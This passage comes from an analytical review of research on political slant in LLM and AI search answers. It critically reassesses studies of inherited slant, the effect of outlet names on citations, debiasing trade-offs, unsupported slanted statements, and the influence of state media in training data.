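Newer models gave less reassuring results. On the first 500 questions, six more recent Qwen and Llama models reproduced 35 to 39% of the non-slanted facts but 41 to 66% of each side's slanted ones. These models may favour slanted material, but the gap may also arise because they paraphrase more loosely, and a loose paraphrase may match a broad judgement more easily than a precise detail. Human coders could check this by matching a sample of the answers to the facts themselves.

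Larger models reproduced more of the slant. In the Qwen2.5 family, going from 7 to 72 billion parameters raised SBias by 7.9 points for the left, 5.8 for the right and 12.5 for the centre. In the Llama 3.1 family, going from 8 to 70 billion raised it by 5.1 points for the left, 8.2 for the right and 3.1 for the centre. Coverage hardly changed in either family. Each SBias score has a margin of error of 5 to 6 points, so most of these differences are uncertain on their own, but all six are increases.

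Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, also found that larger models weren't necessarily more neutral. They had 13 open models summarise sets of complete articles from left, centre and right outlets, and scored the summaries on five measures, such as how evenly they represented the three sides. Medium-sized models generally did best. These scores rely on classifiers that predict a text's political lean, so their weaknesses differ from those of PoliFrameQA's scores. That makes the agreement between the two studies more convincing.

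Summaries can also reduce slant. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* tested the summary features in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet on 13,777 articles from 15 American outlets. A judge model placed each article and summary on a five-point scale from far left to far right. On average, 28.3% of the left-leaning articles and 33.3% of the right-leaning ones got a less slanted summary, and 94.7% of the neutral articles got a neutral one.

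This is compatible with Lai and colleagues' results, in which about seven in ten slanted articles didn't get a milder summary. The judge model also rated framing, tone and evaluative language, which a rewrite can soften without changing the selection of facts. A summary might drop the word "disastrous" but keep all of the article's one-sided evidence.

### Does one side's slant get through more easily?

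Lai and colleagues conclude that the models selectively amplify slant, reproducing right-slanted facts more often than centre-slanted ones. In the full test, the gap was positive for all four ranked models, but every interval includes zero:

| Model | Right minus centre, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | +3.1 | −1.3 to +7.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | +0.9 | −3.5 to +5.3 |
| TxGemma-9B | +2.7 | −1.6 to +7.2 |
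| DeepSeek-7B | +1.8 | −2.7 to +6.1 |

Lai and colleagues acknowledge this and base their argument on all four gaps pointing the same way. If each gap's direction were decided by a coin toss, that would happen one time in eight. The agreement is even weaker evidence than those odds suggest, because the models read the same excerpts. If the right-slanted facts happened to be more relevant to the questions, every model would repeat them more often.

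The pattern also did not hold in further runs. When Lai and colleagues generated new answers to 100 of the questions, the gap stayed positive for TxGemma but changed sign for Qwen2 and DeepSeek. DeepSeek's gap went from +11.0 points in the original run to −10.1 and −6.1 in the new ones. Several of the newer models reproduced centre-slanted facts most often. PoliFrameQA therefore shows that models inherit slanted facts, but not that they reproduce right-slanted facts more often than centre-slanted ones. Narrowing the intervals to 3 points either way would take about 4,100 questions, slightly more than twice the number in the dataset.

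On the 500 questions, seven of eight models reproduced right-slanted facts more often than left-slanted ones, by as much as 12.7 points for Qwen3-32B. This difference could come from the particular facts in those excerpts, and in the full test DeepSeek leaned slightly the other way. It could also come from a preference for the last excerpt, because the models always received them in the order left, centre, right. Huang and colleagues found no significant effect of order in their own summaries, which makes this explanation less likely. Shuffling the excerpts would show whether order caused the difference.

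Neutral facts that only one side reports would be a more sensitive test, since there are nearly four times as many of them as slanted ones. If a model keeps more of these facts from left-leaning sources than from right-leaning ones, its answers may favour the left by omission even when no single fact looks slanted.

Uneven softening is clearer in the browser summaries. Edge softened 53% of right-leaning articles but 34% of left-leaning ones, while Chrome and Comet treated the two sides about equally. Across the three browsers, 41.2% of articles favourable to Republicans got a more neutral summary, compared with 22.6% of articles hostile to them. Examples the researchers read suggest that this gap may come from how articles express praise and hostility. For instance, a model can remove praise by deleting a few adjectives, but a hostile article may consist mainly of reports about what the party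 did.

In a live AI search engine, the mix of pages probably matters more than gaps of a few points. An answer drawn from four left-leaning pages and one right-leaning page will probably slant left even if the engine slightly amplifies the right. PoliFrameQA can't test this because every question comes with one excerpt from each side. Lai and colleagues did add an unrated web passage for two of the models, which lowered SBias by 1 to 6 points.

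The models are another reason for caution. The four ranked models are small and date from 2023 to 2025, and one of them, TxGemma, was designed for drug research. The newer models in the 500-question test are open models with up to 72 billion parameters, not the systems behind ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews. They also had only about 260 words to condense. A search engine that reads several full articles has to leave out far more, so it would probably reproduce a smaller share of the slanted facts, and which ones it chose would matter more.

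### Attempts to remove the slant

Lai and colleagues tried four ways of making LLaMA-2 and Qwen2 more neutral. Two changed only the instructions. One of these defined left, centre and right reporting and asked for balance, and the other added a brief request for neutrality. The remaining two trained the model on pairs of answers, one less slanted than the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the pairs directly, while reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they tried only on LLaMA-2, first uses the pairs to build a scoring model.

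All four methods lowered both BiasRatio and Coverage. The definitions worked best on Qwen2, where they cut SBias by 2 to 5 points on each side, but Coverage fell by 9 points. DPO reduced BiasRatio to a third of its original level for LLaMA-2 and a quarter for Qwen2. It also reduced Coverage from 45% to 23% for LLaMA-2 and from 54% to 21% for Qwen2. Lai and colleagues conclude that debiasing worked mainly by reducing how much the answers covered.

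The answers clearly lost useful facts after DPO, but that doesn't fully explain why BiasRatio fell so much. SBias rose on every side for both models, and an answer with fewer facts overall but more of the slanted ones should have a higher BiasRatio. Perhaps many answers contained no facts at all and counted towards BiasRatio but not SBias. Lai and colleagues also attribute LLaMA-2's low BiasRatio before debiasing to brevity, but its answers averaged 125 words, the longest of the eight models whose lengths they compare. Padding seems a better explanation there.

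Huang and colleagues found a similar drawback when they asked models to be fair. In all three model families they tested, the debiasing instructions reduced the share of the articles' people, places and organisations that appeared in the summaries. Step-by-step instructions improved balance most consistently. None of the instructions did much to make the summaries' sentiment towards the main people and organisations match that of the articles.

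If a company announces a more neutral version of its search engine, an auditor should therefore check what the new answers leave out. Having fewer slanted facts is an improvement only if the answers still include the useful facts.

### Retrieved texts about COVID-19 treatments

PoliFrameQA gives a model all three sides at once. In *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis*, Salari, Delfino and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the retrieved texts all take the same approach. They collected 1,117 academic articles about COVID-19 from 2020 to 2022, some promoting disputed treatments such as hydroxychloroquine and others following the scientific consensus.

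The researchers used a statistical analysis of which word pairs tend to occur together to sort articles into six groups, and kept the five most typical texts from each. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-7B 36 questions, five times each, with and without passages from these texts. They then measured how similar the answers were to the texts in the relevant group, on a scale where 1 means identical.

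With the passages, average similarity in meaning rose from 0.77 to 0.83, and in vocabulary from 0.75 to 0.80. For the group that promotes hydroxychloroquine and similar drugs, similarity in meaning rose from 0.80 to 0.87. Salari and colleagues conclude that the answers moved towards the ideology of the retrieved texts.

The answers moved towards the texts, but the scores don't show that the answers adopted the texts' views, because an answer will share more words and ideas with a passage the model has just read even if it rejects the passage's conclusion. When Gemini was given no passages, its answers still scored 0.75 to 0.81 for similarity to the three groups of texts that favour disputed treatments, yet the one such answer that Salari and colleagues print firmly rejects hydroxychloroquine. Some of the other groups are hardly ideologies. One deals with the pandemic's effects on mental health,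 and another with research ethics and data availability.

The instructions also told the models to use only the retrieved passages. A second version described the group's outlook and told the model to reflect it. With that version, Gemini wrote that hydroxychloroquine with azithromycin "has shown promise" without being given any of the passages, so in that example the instructions, rather than the sources, changed the model's position.

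The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a search engine will recommend a dubious drug because its sources include dubious papers. The paper's text and table are also inconsistent about which differences are statistically significant. A better test would use the same questions and passages, and have coders record whether each answer recommends the treatment without knowing which passages the model was given.

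### What a balanced answer should do with slanted facts

A low SBias can't be the only goal, because Lai and colleagues' measures penalize an answer for every slanted fact it contains. Suppose annotators label the minimum-wage figure on poverty as slanted left and the one on jobs as slanted right. An answer that includes both figures gets an SBias of 100% for each side, the worst possible result, while an answer that includes neither gets zero. Yet the first answer is more useful, and it is balanced.

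An answer can reasonably drop a slanted statement that adds a judgement but no information. For example, it can state what a jury convicted Blagojevich of instead of repeating that he undermined democracy. But dropping a relevant fact because one side likes to cite it can leave the reader with the other side's case.

Attribution suits opinions and predictions, such as the warning from the landlords' group that a rent cap would halt construction. It works less well for undisputed facts. "According to the left-leaning *Lantern*, the senate passed the bill" makes the vote sound disputed.

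Presenting both sides suits disagreements about values, and many readers seem to accept it. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, had 7,434 Americans rate AI answers on 20 contested issues, such as gun control and immigration. They define neutrality by approval. Let $P$ be the set of answers for which no alternative would please one side more without pleasing the other less, and let $s_1(y)$ and $s_2(y)$ be the two sides' approval of answer $y$. The neutral answer is

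$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in P} |s_1(y) - s_2(y)|.$$

Answers with one paragraph for each side did best on 12 of the 20 issues. On a scale from 0 to 1, their approval score was 0.68 among people on the conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among people on the liberal side. Answers that argued only for a reader's own side scored about 0.75, so balance lowered approval only slightly on average. It lowered approval more on some issues, including by 26% among conservatives on abortion. Some participants objected to false balance, including one who wrote that there were no "two sides of this coin" on school vouchers.

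Stray and colleagues chose issues that depend on values and left out purely factual disputes, where readers' approval is a poor measure of whether an answer is good. An answer that gave equal space to the claim that Ukraine shelled its own monastery might please more people, but it would be wrong. The answers they tested also didn't cite sources, so the study can't show how readers react when one side has much better evidence.

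The right treatment therefore depends on the question. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Forum AI's tests, uses a procedure that first classifies the question and then applies rules for its type. Experts from journalism, government and intelligence work drew it up. Under these rules, an answer should correct a loaded premise without overcorrecting and should balance the sides on a question of values. When experts applied the procedure independently, their agreement was 0.72, compared with 0.39 on whether individual claims were true. Judging the whole answer therefore looks more practical than one might expect, although outsiders can't apply the full rules because they are proprietary.

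By these rules, four models with web search gave neutral answers 70% (Grok 4.3) to 83% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the time in May 2026. Among the failures with a clear direction, ChatGPT's leaned left 15.5 times as often as right, and Grok's leaned right 4.2 times as often as left. Wilde and colleagues didn't trace these failures to the pages the models had read, so the slant could come from the sources or from the models.

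*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) lists what a model can do when it can't be neutral: refuse, avoid the issue, present several reasonable views, or openly take a side. For an AI search engine, the last option could mean telling the reader that most of the pages it found lean one way. A reader who learns that four of the five sources lean left can look for others.

*DeepTRACE* (2025) found that AI search engines tended to give one-sided answers to debate questions. "Deep research" agents, which search for longer and write full reports, were more balanced, but their reports were very wordy and contained many unsupported claims.

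An auditor can allow for all this by recording how an answer uses each slanted fact. The answer may state it without qualification, attribute it to someone, or set it beside a relevant fact from the other side. Only the first should count as inherited slant. The auditor should also ask about each topic from more than one side, as OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* does with about 500 questions, five for each of 100 topics. A search engine isn't balanced if it attributes the landlords' warning when a tenant asks but states it as fact when a landlord asks.

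## Separating the effect of the pages, the outlet's name and the model

An auditor who finds that slanted answers cite slanted pages still doesn't know what caused the slant. Suppose an AI search engine answers 100 questions about rent control. The answers that lean left mostly cite the *Lantern*, and those that lean right mostly cite the *Courier*. The engine may have repeated whatever its search returned. The model may already have leaned one way on each question and picked pages to match. Or the wording of the questions may have slanted both the choice of pages and the answers. All three explanations fit this pattern, so collecting 10,000 more answers in the same way wouldn't show which is right.

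An experiment can, because it changes one thing and keeps the rest the same.

| What changes | What stays the same | What a difference shows | Can an outsider run it on a closed product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Question and pages | The model's effect | Only by supplying the pages |
| The pages | Question and model | Inheritance | Only by supplying the pages |
| The outlets' names | Question, model and text | The names' effect | Only by supplying the pages |
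| Search on or off | Question and model | The effect of searching as a whole | Yes, if there is a switch |
| The question's wording | Model and date | The wording's effect on retrieval and writing together | Yes |

To supply the pages, a researcher chooses them and sends them to a model with a question, usually through the company's programming interface. Lai and colleagues did this with PoliFrameQA, so consistent differences between their models' answers come from the models.

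This method works on closed models, but it tests only the last steps of an AI search engine and leaves out the product's own searches, ranking and hidden instructions. GDI came closer to swapping pages in live search when it blocked 191 sites from Claude's results, but it couldn't choose what replaced them.

Retrieval needs a separate experiment, which Tang and colleagues ran using pairs of opposing queries on the same subject. The results tilted towards the query's side whether they counted the top 5 or the top 100. On these pairs, the tilt was about twice as large for two of the six retrievers, OpenAI's and the one that counts shared words, as for the other four.

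Switching search on and off is the easiest experiment for an outsider. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) sent 11,000 real Google queries to GPT-4o-mini with and without its search tool. Tentative words such as "maybe" made up 2.5% of the text without search and 1.5% with it, a drop of 40%. (The paper's headline figure of 60% compares GPT-4o-mini without search to Google's AI Overviews, which use a different model.) Words that express certainty also fell, from 1.0% to 0.7%. The study didn't measure political slant, but removing a hedge can present a party's forecast as fact.

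Switching search on or off can't isolate the effect of the pages' slant, because it also changes the form of the answer, which grew from 87 to 140 words on average in this test. Even if an answer leans left by the same amount with search on and off, the pages may still be responsible for the slant when search is on. The model could lean left when it writes from memory, and copy left-leaning pages when it has them. An auditor would have to replace those pages with right-leaning ones to find out.

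### Which of two articles a model cites

Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, tested whether models prefer to cite one side when given articles from both. They took 1,340 news events from 2024, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning article from AllSides. The articles averaged about 89 words. GPT-4o wrote a question for each event that both articles could answer. Human annotators checked 50 of the questions and found the two articles equally relevant for 94% of them.

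Five models then received each question with both articles and wrote an answer that had to cite exactly one of them. Each model saw the articles in both orders, and Dai and colleagues ran the whole test five times. They summarised the choices in a Citation Preference Index. If a model cites left-leaning articles $L$ times and right-leaning ones $R$ times, then

$$\text{CPI} = \frac{L-R}{L+R} \times 100.$$

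The index runs from −100, when all citations are to right-leaning sources, to +100, when all are to left-leaning sources. All five models scored above zero, from 4.97 for Qwen2.5-7B to 10.64 for Qwen2.5-14B.

The left's share of the citations is $(100 + \text{CPI})/2$, so GPT-4o's score of 9.15 means that 54.6% of its citations went to left-leaning articles and 45.4% to right-leaning ones, a ratio of 1.20. Dai and colleagues describe Qwen2.5-14B as 10.64% more likely to cite the left, but 10.64 is the difference between the two shares in percentage points. The model cited left-leaning articles 24% more often than right-leaning ones.

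Even so, the preference is mild. The ratio of 1.2 in the final choice between two articles is far smaller than the imbalance in Yang's data from live AI search engines, where left-leaning news outlets received at least 20 times as many citations as right-leaning ones. Yang studied other models and rated outlets differently, but most of that imbalance probably arises before the model chooses what to cite, from which pages are available and which ones the search engine retrieves.

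The published confidence intervals also understate the uncertainty in the scores. GPT-4o's interval, 8.09 to 10.21, reflects only the variation between five runs on the same 1,340 events. A different year's news would give a different score. If a model always made the same choice for the same pair of articles, the uncertainty from the choice of events would be about $\pm 196/\sqrt{1340}$, or 5.4 points. In this worst case, GPT-4o's lean would still be statistically significant, but Qwen2.5-7B's would narrowly miss significance.

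### What happened when the names changed

Dai and colleagues repeated the test twice, once with the outlets' names removed and once with the names of the left-leaning and right-leaning outlets swapped. If the text shifts the index by $t$ and the names shift it by $n$, and the two simply add up, the three scores should be

$$\text{shown} = t + n, \qquad \text{removed} = t, \qquad \text{swapped} = t - n.$$

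Half the difference between the first score and the third is then an estimate of $n$.

| Model | Names shown | Names removed | Names swapped | Effect of names, $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.81 | 2.08 | −0.74 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 9.15 | 5.12 | 2.70 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.69 | 1.40 | −4.72 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.97 | 1.21 | −2.75 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.64 | 4.10 | −3.28 | 7.0 |

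For four of the models, the outlets' names affected citations more than the articles' text did, as the paper's title says. When the names were swapped between left-leaning and right-leaning articles, these models began to cite right-leaning articles slightly more often. GPT-4o, however, kept more than half of its lean without the names, and it still cited left-leaning articles more often when they carried right-leaning names.

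In one published example, GPT-4o was asked how many jobs the US economy added in December 2023 and what the unemployment rate was. CNN Business and Fox Business reported the same figures. GPT-4o cited the CNN article when both articles carried their outlets' real names, the Fox article when neither carried a name, and the Fox article again when it carried CNN's name. A preference for CNN's name would produce this pattern, but a single set of answers could also be due to chance.

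The reader gets the same two numbers in all three cases, so the index measures which outlet the model cites. A model can score high on it without writing a slanted answer. The model also had to choose a single page to cite in each answer, whereas live AI search engines usually cite several.

It is unclear whether the preference for certain names is political. Swapping CNN for Fox changes the source's lean, but also its reputation for accuracy, its size and how often it appeared in the model's training data. GPT-4o identified an outlet's lean correctly in 99.8% of cases from the name alone, compared with 63.6% from the text alone, where guessing would give 50%. This shows that the model can recognize an outlet's lean, but not that the lean causes the preference. One could test this by pairing left-leaning and right-leaning outlets that have similar reliability ratings and seeing whether the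 preference disappears.

Any preference that remains after the outlets' names are removed may be for left-leaning content or for clearer writing. Some outlets may also still be identifiable from the text, for example from a phrase like "told Fox News".

Dai and colleagues also ran six conventional retrieval methods on the same articles. With the outlets' names shown, the methods' scores ranged from −2.84 to 1.64, with no consistent lean. So on neutral questions about a balanced pair of articles, the lean appears when the language model chooses which article to cite.

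### How the question changes the preference

An appendix to the paper adds questions that GPT-4o wrote from only one side's article. GPT-4o's index was 24.44 on the left-worded questions and −6.65 on the right-worded ones, a difference of 31 points. The difference was between 31 and 50 points for the other models. Swapping the names on neutral questions moved the index by only 6 to 14 points.

The wording of the question therefore had a much larger effect than the outlet's name. This is probably partly because a question written from one article may ask about something the other doesn't mention. In that case, citing the article that answers the question isn't a fault.

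The effect of the names persists on left-worded questions but varies by model on right-worded ones, although Dai and colleagues write that it persists when the questions are slanted. On right-worded questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored −17.86 with the real names and −10.50 with swapped ones, so the names shifted its citations to the right instead of the left. GPT-4o-mini showed a weaker version of the same reversal. These two models may favour outlets that match the asker's apparent politics, rather than always favouring the left. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B still favoured left-leaning names, and the results for Qwen2.5-14B follow neither pattern.

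If that is right, an audit that uses only neutral questions will miss part of the effect of outlets' names. Asking each question in three wordings, and testing each wording with the names shown, hidden and swapped, would measure the full effect.

### Why asking for neutrality backfired

Dai and colleagues tried two instructions to reduce the lean. The first was to give answers and citations that were "unbiased and free from reliance on stereotypes". The second was to analyse the possible political bias of each article before doing the same. In nearly every case, the models cited left-leaning articles even more often.

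The paper concludes that the bias is inherent in the models. That could explain why the instructions failed to reduce it, but not why it grew. The gaps between the three naming conditions stayed about the same, which suggests that the bias also grew when the names were hidden. If so, the instructions changed how the models judged the text.

One possible reason is the word "stereotypes", which people mostly use when discussing prejudice against social groups. It may have steered the models towards articles that sound more careful about those groups. Another is that a model told to avoid bias also avoids combative wording. The right-leaning articles in this collection used words like "accuse" more often, so they would be cited less. Nobody has tested either explanation. A simple first test would be to run the instruction again without the word "stereotypes".

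General instructions to be fair have failed in other research too. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) told models not to favour any news source (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*). The instruction had little effect, and sometimes increased the models' preference for left-leaning and centre articles.

Specific information about a source is better at reducing a model's bias. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied models that choose between products from different online shops. Telling a model that a shop's web address had nothing to do with the price barely changed its choices. Telling it that the shop it usually avoided was cheap reduced its preference for the other shop by 7 to 23 percentage points. But this replaces one bias with another, and it works only if someone already knows which source the model avoids.

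### Outlet names in later tests

Khan and colleagues' study comes closest to replicating the main result. They asked 12 models, including GPT-4.1-mini, to choose one of three articles, from the left, centre and right, on each of 3,855 events from AllSides. They showed, hid or swapped the outlets' names. The larger models tended to favour left-leaning and centre outlets' names, and they chose right-leaning articles more often when the articles carried those names. Smaller models had weaker preferences.

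Khan and colleagues asked the models to judge news by its journalistic standards. An outlet's record is evidence about its standards, so the models had a good reason to use the outlet's name, and doing so isn't necessarily a bias. The experiment shows that the name can outweigh the text, but not that a model would rely on the name as much when it only has to answer a question.

Song and colleagues tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on shopping, hotels and academic papers. They first had the models search the web, then hid the sources and restored them in steps. In nine of eleven models, the web address alone accounted for more than 80% of the effect of showing the source. When they kept a product's description the same and changed only the shop, GPT-5.6-Luna chose the product 27 percentage points more often under a preferred shop's name. The difference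 for academic papers was 14 percentage points.

An auditor who repeats the news experiments therefore has to hide the web address as well as the outlet's name. The study can't show how strong the effect is for political news, but its results make it likely that models newer than those of 2024 are still sensitive to names.

It also shows how such a preference can arise without political intent. Song and colleagues trained three small models to choose the better of two products, and arranged the examples so that one invented shop had the better product 80% of the time. When the two products were equally good, the trained models still chose that shop in 70 to 75% of cases. A model that often saw one newspaper's articles rated as better during training could learn to favour that newspaper in the same way.

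Source names can affect the content of an answer as well as its links. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave models two conflicting statements from different types of source. All the models favoured governments over newspapers and newspapers over private individuals. That order is sensible for a question about a registration deadline, but dangerous when a defence ministry falsely announces that it has captured a village.

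### Statements that no page supports

Slant can also enter through statements the model adds on its own. *Directional Hallucinations* (Wang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in answers about 21,727 American news articles from 2012 to 2022. Llama 3 wrote one neutral question for each article, and four models answered it using only that article.

A program called ANAH-v2 flagged each sentence in the answers that the article didn't support. It flagged 7.8% of the sentences by GPT-4o-mini, about 14% of those by Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and 21.3% of those by DeepSeek 7B. A second program classified the flagged sentences as left-leaning or right-leaning, excluding those from answers about centrist articles. It labelled 67.5% of them left-leaning. When the article came from a right-leaning outlet, the share was still 63.2%.

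If the labels are right, most of this slant comes from the model, because the article doesn't contain the statement and the model was given no other page. In a live AI search engine, an unsupported statement might instead come from a page that the engine read but didn't cite.

The article's lean still has some influence. Wang and colleagues report how often a flagged sentence matched the lean of its article, which implies that about 70% of the flagged sentences about left-leaning articles leaned left. The share is only about 7 points lower for right-leaning articles. Part of this difference may come from the mix of stories, because the collection has 10,261 left-leaning articles and only 7,214 right-leaning ones, so the two sets can't match story for story.

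The result depends on the program that assigned the labels, which was right about 74% of the time when tested on whole articles. It recognised 77% of the left-leaning articles and 70% of the right-leaning ones, and so labelled slightly more than half of a balanced set as left. That can't explain the finding. If it made the same errors on the flagged sentences, the true left-leaning share would be even higher:

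$$\frac{0.675 + 0.70 - 1}{0.77 + 0.70 - 1} \approx 80\%.$$

But the program was trained on headlines and article texts, and here it had to classify single sentences. It also had no neutral option, so it had to label even a sentence like "The vote took place on Tuesday" as left or right, and it may tend to label such sentences as left. In that case, two thirds of the flagged sentences would look left-leaning even if the models had no slant.

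Wang and colleagues compared their result with 50%, the share expected if the program did not favor the left-leaning label. A better baseline is the share it labels left-leaning among the roughly 100,000 sentences in the same answers that the articles do support. If that share is half, the drift is real, but if it is 65%, nearly all of the apparent drift disappears. Until someone runs this check, the finding is suggestive at best.

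There is some independent evidence that the models were guessing. When a model is uncertain, it spreads its probabilities over many possible next words. The three open models were much more uncertain when they wrote unsupported sentences than when they wrote supported ones. For DeepSeek and Llama, but not for Mistral, greater uncertainty also went with a higher chance of a left-leaning label.

Even taken at face value, the effect on a typical answer is modest. A hundred sentences by GPT-4o-mini would contain about five unsupported statements that lean left and two or three that lean right.

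### Slant from the training data

When the model itself adds slant, the cause may be the text it learned from. In *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, a public training dataset, for text that overlaps with Chinese state media. They compared it with newspaper articles that follow scripts from the Chinese government and with articles from an official app. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the dataset's Chinese-language part. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24% for some search terms.

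Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread to other parts of the web, so a company that excluded state media sites from its training data would still leave most of them in.

To test the effect of this material, Waight and colleagues trained the open model Llama 2 13B further on the scripted articles. After training on 6,400 of them, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects. When the researchers asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but the answer from the model with the most training on scripted articles described China as a democratic country.

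Outsiders can't run this experiment on a closed model, because it requires changing the training data while keeping the questions the same. Waight and colleagues varied the language of the questions instead. A model answering in Chinese draws more on Chinese training text, so they asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared the answers in pairs, all translated into one language, without knowing which had been written in Chinese. On questions about China, they judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On other questions, the figure was about 50%.

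The pattern extends to other countries. Across 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their language's speakers, models were more favourable to the government in the local language where the press was less free. This is only a correlation, and switching languages changes more than the influence of state media. For example, Chinese writers with no ties to the state may also be kinder to China than English-language writers. The extra-training experiment makes state media a plausible cause, but nobody outside the companies can check how closely the experiment resembles the training of a commercial model.

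The study makes results on AI search engines in other languages harder to interpret. NewsGuard found that chatbots repeat more pro-China falsehoods in Mandarin than in English. This difference could come from the pages they retrieve, their training, or both. To separate these causes, an auditor could give a model the same pages and ask the same question in each language. Any remaining difference can't come from the choice of pages.

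Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, attributes the slant to a later stage of training, when companies teach models to be helpful, harmless and honest. He argues that avoiding harm and respecting scientific consensus fit left-wing principles better than right-wing ones, so a model trained this way must lean left.

This may explain some answers about climate change or discrimination, but not why a model would prefer CNN's name on a report about job figures. "Inevitable" also seems too strong, because Forum AI found that Grok's slanted answers leaned right about four times as often as left. Hagendorff could reply that xAI has deliberately moved away from these principles, but that would make the lean a company's choice.

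Khan and colleagues have evidence that this later training matters. Two of their models started from the same version of Llama but were trained differently afterwards, and their preferences for sources differed markedly. This doesn't show which way such training usually shifts a model's preferences, or how much of the slant was there before it.

### Repeating the tests on current models

Most of these experiments used models that are now old. Dai and colleagues tested models from 2024, Wang and colleagues tested models of a similar age, and the Nature study's main experiments used models from 2023 and 2024.

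Only the Nature study has a direct replication on much newer models. Messing, a co-author, reports that every current model tested is still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers in the local language is −0.89. The newer models also complete distinctive state-media phrases from memory much more often than the older ones did. DeepSeek V4 Pro is strongly favourable to China in both languages, so comparing its Chinese and English answers would understate its slant.

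Nobody seems to have directly replicated the other two studies on the models behind today's AI search engines. Adding the baseline missing from Wang and colleagues' study wouldn't require new answers, since the supported sentences already exist. Repeating the main test by Dai and colleagues would take 8,040 answers per model (1,340 questions × two orders × three treatments of the names). Their code and data are public, but current models may have seen the 2024 articles in training, so a new test should use more recent news.
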